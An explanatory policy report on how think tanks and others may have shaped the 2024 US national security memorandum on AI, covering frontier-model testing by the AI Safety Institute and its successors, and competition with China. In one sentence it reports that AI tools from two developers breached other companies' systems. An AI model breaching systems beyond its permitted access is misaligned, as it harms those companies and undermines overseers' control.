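# Think Tanks and the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

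## What the memorandum was and how outsiders could shape it

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on how the United States government should promote, test and use artificial intelligence for national security. *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a White House fact sheet released the same day, described it as the first national security memorandum on AI, based on the premise that advances at the frontier of AI would soon have significant implications for national security and foreign policy. The memorandum gave orders to government agencies and left cooperation by AI companies voluntary. It stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed its replacement, NSPM-11, which the Council on Foreign Relations assessed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo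 Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

Congress had no vote on the memorandum, so anyone who wanted to change it had to reach a small number of officials in the White House and the security agencies. Those officials depended on outsiders for much of their knowledge of AI. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, explained why at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript published as *International AI Policy*, 2024). The government understood nuclear technology, radar and the early internet well because the Defense Department had paid for them. Private companies paid for the newest AI systems, and many officials understood those less well. Companies, think tanks and advocacy groups could all help officials understand AI, and they wanted different things from the government.

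### The order that required it

Biden had commissioned the memorandum a year earlier, in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, his general order on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 10.1 of the order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. For systems that affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to meet minimum standards, including checks on data quality, action against discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. OMB issued the rules in March 2024 as memo M-24-10.

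Subsection 10.1(i) exempted AI that forms part of a national security system, meaning a government information system for intelligence, military or related work. It left such systems to the memorandum required by section 4.8, which gave the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a proposed text to the president. That text had to guide agencies in adopting AI and set specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI. Some safeguards were therefore certain from October 2023, but outsiders could still argue about how strong they should be and who would check them.

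Section 4.8 made no provision for public comment on the memorandum. In section 4.6 of the same order, by contrast, Biden told the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society publicly about AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and to base a report on what it heard. Researchers can compare the comments from such a consultation with the resulting report, but the order created no equivalent record for the memorandum.

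The 270-day deadline for the proposed memorandum fell on 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the final version 90 days later. Because the deadline applied only to the proposal, the gap does not show that the drafters were late, and Buchanan told CSIS that the White House had completed everything in the order on time. A letter that reached the White House in July therefore arrived near the end of the scheduled drafting period, but still three months before the text was final.

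### Structure and calendar

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security; and to work with allies on a stable international framework for governing the technology. Most of the memorandum concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

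A classified annex covers further matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official told reporters the day before publication that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", according to a White House transcript. Nobody outside government can compare proposals on these threats with the annex, so any judgement about influence can cover only the public text.

The White House published a companion document on the same day, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The memorandum lists what the Framework must contain at a minimum, such as prohibited uses, safeguards for "high-impact" uses and a procedure for waivers, and leaves the detailed rules to the Framework. In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston wrote that one reason for keeping the two documents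 separate is that each has its own procedure for updates, and the Framework is easier to amend. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council (NSC), where the second-ranking officials of the departments meet, was responsible for approving the Framework and reviewing it periodically. In his speech presenting the memorandum, Sullivan promised regular updates, since new capabilities and legal questions might emerge. Groups that wanted tighter limits could benefit from this arrangement because the deputies could change a rule without going back to the president, but the deputies could also use that power to loosen the rules.

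The memorandum's deadlines run from the day of signature. These are the main ones in the public text, with inauguration day for comparison:

| Day | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | A working group on buying AI for defence and intelligence |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | A coordination group of the security agencies' chief AI officers |
| 88 | 20 January 2025 | *Inauguration of President Trump* |
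| 90 | 22 January 2025 | A meeting on faster visa processing; a review of intelligence priorities; a committee on AI talent |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | A State Department strategy on international AI norms; classified testing capacity at two agencies |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | The AI Safety Institute's first tests and guidance; departments' own rules under the Framework; studies of AI talent and competitiveness |
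| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Recommendations for changes to procurement rules |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First reports to the president on all of this work |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | The coordination group's first joint report |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only the memorandum's first two deadlines fell under Biden, and both were for setting up committees. Nearly everything outsiders had lobbied for came due under his successor.

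The day after the memorandum's release, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the text. In it, Vivek Chilukuri, who directs CNAS's technology programme, warned that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration chose "to take up the baton". Chilukuri added that agencies often resist reform, so the plan would need years of sustained pressure from the top. At CSIS, Allen and Goldston made the same point about timing and noted that it applied whoever won the election, since Biden was leaving office either way. The Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, but Allen and Goldston thought Trump might cancel only parts of the memorandum. Buchanan, with 42 days left in the job, predicted "far more continuity than not continuity".

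Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 88 days after the memorandum was issued, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In a later order, published in the Federal Register on 31 January 2025, he told his advisers to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The memorandum fell within that review because its opening states that it fulfils section 4.8 of that order. It nevertheless remained in force for more than sixteen months after the revocation, and the last deadline in the table had passed seven weeks before Trump replaced it. A proposal could therefore be included in the text, stay there until every deadline had passed, and still produce nothing if the agencies did not act.

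### Outside input and evidence of influence

Outsiders wrote letters to the memorandum's drafters, published earlier reports on the same questions, and commented on the memorandum after its release. These letters, reports and comments differ a good deal as evidence of outside influence.

The influence of letters is the easiest to test, because each has a date, an addressee and a list of requests that a reader can check against the memorandum's final text. The main example is a July 2024 letter on the government's own use of AI. Even if every request matches the final text, the drafters may already have decided on those points before the letter came.

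Reports written earlier for a general audience are harder to connect to the text. For example, the memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, including its "socio-technical" side, which concerns how people and organisations work with machines. Bill Drexel of CNAS welcomed this in the think tank's comments and pointed out that it had been a major theme of *Catalyzing Crisis*, a CNAS report on AI and catastrophes. Drexel did not say that the drafters took the idea from the report, and the overlap alone cannot show that they did.

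Much of what think tanks wrote about the memorandum appeared after Biden had signed it, so it could not have changed the text. This includes the CNAS comments and *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Just Security, a law and policy site, also published its criticism that agencies had no duty to report to Congress too late to affect the text. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research lab, published the latest of these pieces, *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three days before the inauguration. Its reviewers found the term "national security systems" too broad. Such criticism could only affect what came later: the departments' own rules, revisions of the Framework, or the replacement.

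In the same week as the press briefing, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a paper on errors and privacy risks in commercial AI products used for national security. The paper came out too late to have shaped the memorandum. When a reporter asked about it at the briefing, an official replied that colleagues were "acutely aware" of such concerns, and then described how agencies approve and test systems. Someone who read the paper and the memorandum side by side a year later might wrongly conclude that the memorandum was responding to the paper.

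An official's statement that a provision came from a particular group would be good evidence of influence. So would a record of consultation, such as a list of meetings or a file of comments, though it would show only who had access and on what subject, not whether the access made a difference. Shared wording can be strong evidence if the phrase is unusual and appeared outside government first, but it is weak if everyone in the field was using the same words.

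Resemblance between a group's proposal and the memorandum does not by itself prove influence. The clearest example is risk-management practices. A group that called for them in the spring of 2024 would have found them in the memorandum that October, but Biden had already required them in section 4.8. Drafters and outside experts also read the same research and followed the same events, so they could have reached the same view independently. A lack of evidence does not rule out influence either, because a closed process leaves few public traces and a group may have persuaded an official in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

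### What officials said about their sources

The most direct statement about the memorandum's sources came from officials, who told CSIS that early American strategy documents on nuclear weapons and space directly inspired it. Allen and Goldston cited NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a massive military build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. They called the analogy imperfect because the AI memorandum proposed no such build-up. When Allen raised the comparison again in December 2024, Buchanan declined to put the memorandum in the same category, but said AI was as important as the earlier technologies. NSC-68 seems to have been a model for the kind of document the drafters wanted, a broad strategy for a new technology, but it cannot have been their source for who should test AI models or when an agency may waive a safeguard.

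Officials said very little about outside advice. At the press briefing they described "a policy process over the last year or so" and a group of government lawyers working alongside it, but mentioned no consultation with think tanks or advocacy groups about the text. Sullivan, speaking at the National Defense University on the day of release, thanked colleagues in the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for producing the memorandum. He said he had met scientists, heads of AI laboratories, researchers and "civil society advocates" over four years, but he cited these meetings to show how far experts disagree about the future pace of AI, and he named no think tank. Later in the speech he credited long conversations with "allies, industry, and partners" for a different policy, on the spread of AI and advanced chips abroad.

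The evidence of industry influence is somewhat clearer. In the podcast *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), Gavoor, a law professor who attended the launch, reported Sullivan as saying that significant parts of the private sector had asked for the memorandum. The published speech contains no such line, though Sullivan may have said it in a discussion afterwards. Gavoor also thought that Silicon Valley's influence was "undoubtedly" in the document, because it eases the adoption of AI more than it restricts it. This is weak evidence, since a document can match the industry's preferences without the industry having shaped it.

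Buchanan gave firmer evidence. He told CSIS that in September 2024 the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council met the heads of AI companies, along with chip makers, data-centre builders and electric utilities. They discussed what was holding up construction, and did so before the memorandum came out because they "knew it was coming". The final text, issued weeks later, gives the chief of staff's office the job of speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. Buchanan's account is official confirmation of the meeting, but it does not prove that the companies wrote or changed the provision. No official described a comparable meeting with think tanks.

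Neither the memorandum nor Sullivan's speech names the individual drafters, so their careers are hard to trace. Buchanan is the clearest link to a think tank. Before he entered government, he was a professor at Georgetown and a senior fellow at CSET, and before that he worked at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on security policy. When asked whether Biden's AI documents read like the work of different administrations, he said they came from "the same people".

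As a professor, Buchanan had argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that computing power, more than data, would decide the competition in AI. The memorandum likewise treats computing power as a foundation of the American lead. An idea can reach the White House without anyone lobbying for it when its author takes a job there. Buchanan's career is good evidence that the people in charge of AI policy were familiar with think tank research. It does not show that CSET as an institution asked for any particular provision, or that the drafters were more open to proposals from his former colleagues than to those from anyone else.

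## Who should test frontier models: the role given to the AI Safety Institute

The United States already had a government body for testing frontier models, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), when Biden signed the memorandum. AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, AISI announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It was less clear how much of the testing AISI should lead, how much should go to the security agencies, and whether developers should be free to refuse testing.

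### Proposals before the memorandum

In its response to the memorandum, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank on the security risks of new technology, listed three of its reports on the dangers of advanced AI (IST, 2024). *How Does Access Impact Risk*, from December 2023, divided the dangers into six kinds, such as malicious use and taking humans out of the loop, and assessed how each changes with the degree of access to a model. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* dealt only with malicious use, and set out ways to reduce that risk at seven stages in the life of an AI system. *The Implications of AI in Cybersecurity* reviewed how attackers and defenders use AI and made seven recommendations.

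IST compared its six risks with the nine that agencies must mitigate under the memorandum, and found the two lists "easily correlated". The nine are in section 4.2, which covers the government's own use of AI, so the overlap has little bearing on who should test a company's model. Section 3.3 is a closer match, since it required AISI to advise developers on managing risk from before development through release. But engineers commonly organise risk work by stages, and IST did not claim that the drafters had used its reports.

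CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* is no better as a source for AISI's role. The overlap that Drexel noticed is in section 3.3(h), which covers safety research and does not determine who runs the tests.

The government's own earlier decisions explain AISI's role better. The drafters said the testing provisions were consistent with Executive Order 14110 and clarified each agency's responsibilities. A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI, but also pointed to guidance and company agreements that AISI already had. The memorandum seems mostly to have confirmed AISI's role in work it had already begun.

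### How section 3.3 divided the work

Biden divided testing by type of risk and level of secrecy. Subsection 3.3(c) of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024, archived by AGORA) made AISI the government's primary contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. Commerce had to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified tests before release, while other agencies ran classified tests in their own fields.

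| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA), with AISI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | No lead agency; the Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI to draw up a plan |
| Models acting autonomously | AISI | None assigned |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Energy Department, with AISI and the NSA |

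AISI had 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the creation of other models with these abilities. AISI would then report the risks it found and possible remedies to the developer and the national security adviser before the model was released.

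By the same deadline, AISI had to write guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse and checking that safeguards work. It also had to develop or recommend benchmarks (standard tests) for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. If AISI or another agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would warn the developer.

Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. AISI had to report to the president within 270 days, and at least once a year after that. The report had to summarise what the tests had found, whether the problems needed fixing, how well any fixes worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough.

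The Energy Department received the most detailed instructions. It had 120 days to try to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, including automated evaluations and an interface for red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It also needed legal and technical ways to move companies' models securely into its facilities. Within 180 days it had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after receiving it. The evaluators would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable, since an adversary with a copy could also train it further.

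AISI needed the companies' cooperation for all of its own tests. The memorandum required it to "pursue" the two tests "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could comply without testing anything if developers refused. Section 3.3 gave AISI no power to delay a model's release and no duty to publish its findings.

Subsection 3.3(d) made agencies, rather than AISI, responsible for evaluating the AI systems they wanted for national security purposes. For example, AISI could test whether a model that a company planned to release to the public would help someone build a chemical weapon. But if the Pentagon wanted to use that model for planning operations, it had to test whether the model was fit for that purpose.

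### What outside experts thought of the arrangement

Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, welcomed the enduring testing capability because many of the tasks in Executive Order 14110 had been one-time reports. He expected that by 2030 developers would be training models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, so a single round of tests would soon be out of date.

Withers also supported classified testing. Governments hold specialised data that can make a model much more capable in areas such as weapons, and testers without that data may underestimate what a hostile state could do with the model. He warned that agencies would have to protect the secret data they used, and that other countries might mistake the tests for weapons work. The drafters shared the second worry and required the plan for classified biological and chemical tests to include safeguards against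 that misunderstanding.

At CSET, Colin Shea-Blymyer was more concerned about whether AISI could do the work. He counted eight deliverables due within a year for which AISI was fully or partly responsible. Before the memorandum, AISI had mostly written guidance and best practices. Now it also had to test models, develop benchmarks, judge whether safeguards worked, and coordinate with industry and other agencies, without significant funding or staff. Shea-Blymyer thought it was unclear how responsibility was divided between AISI and expert agencies such as the NSA. He also feared that companies would complain to AISI when a government buyer dropped their products. AISI could answer such complaints well by citing subsection 3.3(d), but it would still have to explain the distinction to the companies.

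The biosecurity tasks show how much other work depended on AISI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists these tasks without judging them. AISI had to test models for their ability to speed up biological weapons development, write guidance on measuring that ability, and help plan the classified tests. Agencies that released their own models trained largely on biological data had to follow AISI's guidance, but only once it existed, so a delay at AISI would also delay the agencies' safeguards.

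### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted the government to go further. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the institute's policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry praised the decision to strengthen AISI but called for a move from voluntary commitments to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". The statement did not specify those requirements. The weaknesses of section 3.3 are a large part of the case for them. A developer that expects bad results has the most reason to refuse a test, and may release the model even if AISI finds a serious danger.

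Supporters of voluntary testing think the government can get companies' cooperation without regulating them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in May 2025 that people want somewhere to go to find out whether a model is safe, and promised "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told CIO Dive that voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security. Another argument is that testers need the companies' models and expertise, and a developer may be more open with a body that cannot punish it.

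So far the largest American developers have mostly agreed to take part. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing testing agreements, MeriTalk reported. This weakens the argument that companies will refuse, at least while testing demands little of them. It is still unclear what a company would do if the testers wanted it to delay a valuable product. An agreement also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Both companies already had agreements by then, though compulsory tests might have missed the problem too.

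### From AISI to CAISI

AISI had begun testing before Biden left office. The EA Crux Project wiki lists a joint American and British evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet just before its December 2024 entries.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but largely kept its role in testing. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that he wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, though the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, which nearly repeated the wording of section 3.3(c), still in force at the time. The centre would also work with the defence and intelligence agencies on evaluations. Its one new kind of job was to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign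 governments.

Shea-Blymyer's concern about resources proved reasonable. CIO Dive reported worries about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. The centre's leadership was also unstable. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was forced out as director after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and had resigned by 20 July, leaving NIST's director in charge.

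CAISI nevertheless continued to test models under Trump. It published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities.

### The order of 2 June 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration had become more worried about what frontier models could do. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) said one reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model highly skilled at finding flaws in computer code. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities.

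Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring those abilities. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". These partners get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The order gave NIST only a consulting role in designing the process, through the Commerce Secretary.

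Developers' participation remains voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that its testing provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or government approval before release. The Future of Life Institute had asked for compulsory requirements in general, and the order excludes these two, which are the strictest kind.

BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final order allows 30 days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The shorter period is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it. Even this comparison can't be made for the 2024 memorandum, because no draft of it is public.

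A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a dispute inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing partly that its public work had shown how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Section 3.3 would not have prevented the pause even if Trump had kept it, because it required AISI to report to the president, not to the public.

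The new testing process is also hard for outsiders to examine. Officials finished its framework by early August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Analysts cannot count the 2026 framework's deliverables from a published text, as Shea-Blymyer could for AISI in 2024.

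By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still describes it as industry's primary contact for testing. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The version carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), says the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

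Some work on testing methods still reached the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, in October through a partnership with the centre. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. The pause therefore seems to affect findings about particular models more than testing methods.

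### Whether testing moved to the security agencies

Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 three days after signing the June order. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote in his and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that Biden had routed the testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian body, while Trump's approach "brings testing in-house".

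This comparison mixes two kinds of test. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals mainly with AI that the security agencies adopt for their own work. It requires the agencies to test those systems and gives the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods. Section 3.3(d) of Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already left such tests to the agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, saw more continuity than change in NSPM-11, and on this point the two memoranda support him.

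NSPM-11 affected the testing of models for public release in one way, by removing the presidential memorandum that had assigned CAISI its role as industry's main contact. Trump rescinded all of Biden's memorandum, including section 3.3, and the new text does not mention NIST or CAISI. The centre kept its role and its agreements. NSPM-11 also directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, though the purpose is to protect the companies' technology.

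The June order is better evidence for Nguyen's view, but only for cyber risks, because it does not address biological or chemical ones. Under section 3.3 of the memorandum, the NSA ran classified cyber tests in coordination with AISI, which led the unclassified ones. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models the new process covers. CAISI may still have a substantial part in the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, and that CAISI's agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical risks.

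The NSA's new authority has already prompted a proposal from another think tank, the Federation of American Scientists. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposed independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. This would take extra time and resources, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and government agencies would keep the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would give it a public role in a process where it is now only consulted.

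## Competition with China: talent, computing power, protection of AI companies and faster adoption

Much of the memorandum is about keeping and using the American lead in AI. The public text never names China, but Allen and Goldston of CSIS read most of it as a plan to outcompete China. They also thought it would help allies understand why the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The United States had justified the restrictions by citing the Chinese military's use of the chips, which some allies thought too narrow a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum gave them a fuller reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI.

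### What Biden ordered

Section 3.1 of the memorandum made bringing foreign AI experts to the United States a national security priority. The State Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract people skilled in AI and related fields such as chip design. The national security adviser had to convene agencies to explore faster visa processing, including fewer referrals for extra security checks. The Council of Economic Advisers had to study the market for AI talent at home and abroad.

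The same section dealt with computing power. The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate faster permits and incentives for data centres, and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre links that serve them. Defence, energy and intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI when building their own computing facilities. The National Science Foundation had to share computing power with universities and nonprofits through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in January 2024. Kyle Miller of CSET noted it was unclear whether the programme would get any new computers.

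Section 3.2 extended counterintelligence to the AI industry. Officials had to review intelligence priorities so that agencies could better identify foreign threats to AI developers and chip makers. The director of national intelligence had to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model much cheaper for others to recreate or use. A model's weights are the main example. Sullivan said in his speech that agencies would also give developers timely warnings about cyberattacks and spying.

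Section 4.1, on adoption, required agencies to revise their hiring policies and a working group to recommend changes to federal procurement rules. The changes were meant to speed up purchases, set objective measures of safety, and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The Pentagon also had to study whether it could develop AI jointly with allies.

### Proposals that came first

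RAND (2024), a large research organisation, had published *Securing AI Model Weights* by June 2024. The report explains that weights are an attractive target because stealing them avoids the expense of training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but a thief with the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. It concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

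The think tank Institute for Progress began a series on data centres on 10 June 2024. The institute's *Compute in America* (2024) set three goals for the construction boom, listed in the table below. In September the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy group, argued for a different strategy. It thought relying on a few unregulated "national champions" was itself a security risk, and wanted the government to own part of the AI industry's infrastructure and regulate the rest like a utility.

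| Proposal | Nearest provision in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| RAND: keep weights on a few monitored systems that fewer people can access | Weights count as critical technical artifacts, but companies get no instructions on storing them |
| RAND: set up programmes against insider threats | Government help for developers against foreign spying (3.2) |
| RAND: start work on secure hardware and isolated networks | Agencies to prioritise research on the security of AI systems (3.3) |
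| Institute for Progress: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States | Faster permits and incentives for data centres (3.1) |
| Institute for Progress: unleash next-generation energy technologies | Faster permits for clean power, with no particular technology named (3.1) |
| Institute for Progress: speed up technology to protect AI from theft | The same security research (3.3) |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator: publicly owned computing, data and models | Research computing for outsiders and agencies' own facilities (3.1) |
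| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator: utility-style regulation of AI companies | None |

Neither the memorandum nor Sullivan's speech credits any of these groups. The evidence of contact with the government is strongest for RAND. Its report *AI Security* (2024) thanks Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, and six of the people interviewed for it were government security staff. In July 2024 RAND held an event on the report with panellists from CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center. People in the White House and the security agencies therefore knew about the work months before Biden signed the memorandum. But RAND interviewed officials to learn from them, so ideas may have passed from the government to RAND. The report also addressed its advice to AI companies and left government action outside its scope, so it cannot have been a blueprint for section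 3.2.

There is no comparable record of contact for the Institute for Progress. A better documented possible source of the permit provision is the September 2024 meeting between White House officials and companies that build and power data centres. When the Institute for Progress wrote in 2025 that parts of its agenda had "already begun", it cited Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, not the memorandum.

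### Whether the orders could preserve the lead

Janet Egan of CNAS argued that restricting China's access to chips would not be enough if the United States could not build its own data centres. Slow permits and scarce power were already sending investment to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and companies might train more of their advanced models abroad. The second piece in the Institute for Progress series, which cites events from September 2024, said that AI data centres worldwide could need over 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while forecasts showed American power generation growing by only 30 gigawatts.

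Sullivan said the country needed to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years, when its generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. Allen and Goldston pointed out that the memorandum only told the chief of staff's office to "coordinate", because Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and permits. They still saw the choice of the chief of staff, rather than the Energy Department alone, as a sign that the White House considered the matter urgent.

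Egan wrote that a lead in computing power would be worth little if a rival could steal the finished models. She doubted that data centres could keep out a capable foreign state without more help from the security agencies, and welcomed the decision to protect other secrets as well as model weights. The memorandum offers companies that help, but does not address their reasons for spending too little on security. According to the Institute for Progress, a developer that spends enough to stop elite state hackers may fall behind its competitors. In 2025 the institute proposed giving companies faster permits and help with energy only if they met security requirements. The memorandum includes both permits and protection, but does not make one a condition of the other.

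The immigration provisions drew praise but also a warning of political opposition. Paul Scharre of CNAS called barriers to skilled immigration America's "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition. His colleague Constanza Vidal Bustamante agreed that foreign talent could help while the country trained more of its own workers, which takes years. But she noted that the provisions mentioned domestic talent only briefly and that they ordered nothing specific to develop it, and she expected opposition from both parties. The political tension was greatest in chip manufacturing, where Biden had promoted his subsidies as a source of good jobs for Americans. She also asked what "appropriate vetting" of foreign experts would mean, for example whether ties to a Chinese institution would disqualify someone.

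Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation saw a bigger danger in US antitrust policy. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* praised the measures to support and protect the industry, but criticised the administration for ignoring its own antitrust regulators. Castro thought that breaking up large technology companies would help China catch up. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argued nearly the opposite. The memorandum tells agencies to promote competition when they choose contractors, but takes no position on breaking up the companies.

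### Whether the government could use the lead

Scharre's main criticism was that the memorandum presented the United States' position too favorably. He argued that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, then the lead "doesn't amount to much". Sullivan similarly warned that America could have the best team and lose because it never put it on the field. But the argument depends on how quickly China's military adopts AI, and Scharre gave no figure for that. If the Chinese military were as slow as the Pentagon, the American lead would still provide some advantage.

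Sam Bresnick of CSET questioned how much frontier models would help, since their plausible uses in military decision-making and logistics were largely unproven. The memorandum did not discuss smaller models that can run on drones and other equipment, although these models already had many applications. Bresnick thought the administration was right to worry about Chinese systems that support commanders' decisions. China's military is highly centralised, and some Chinese experts hope that AI will help it decide faster.

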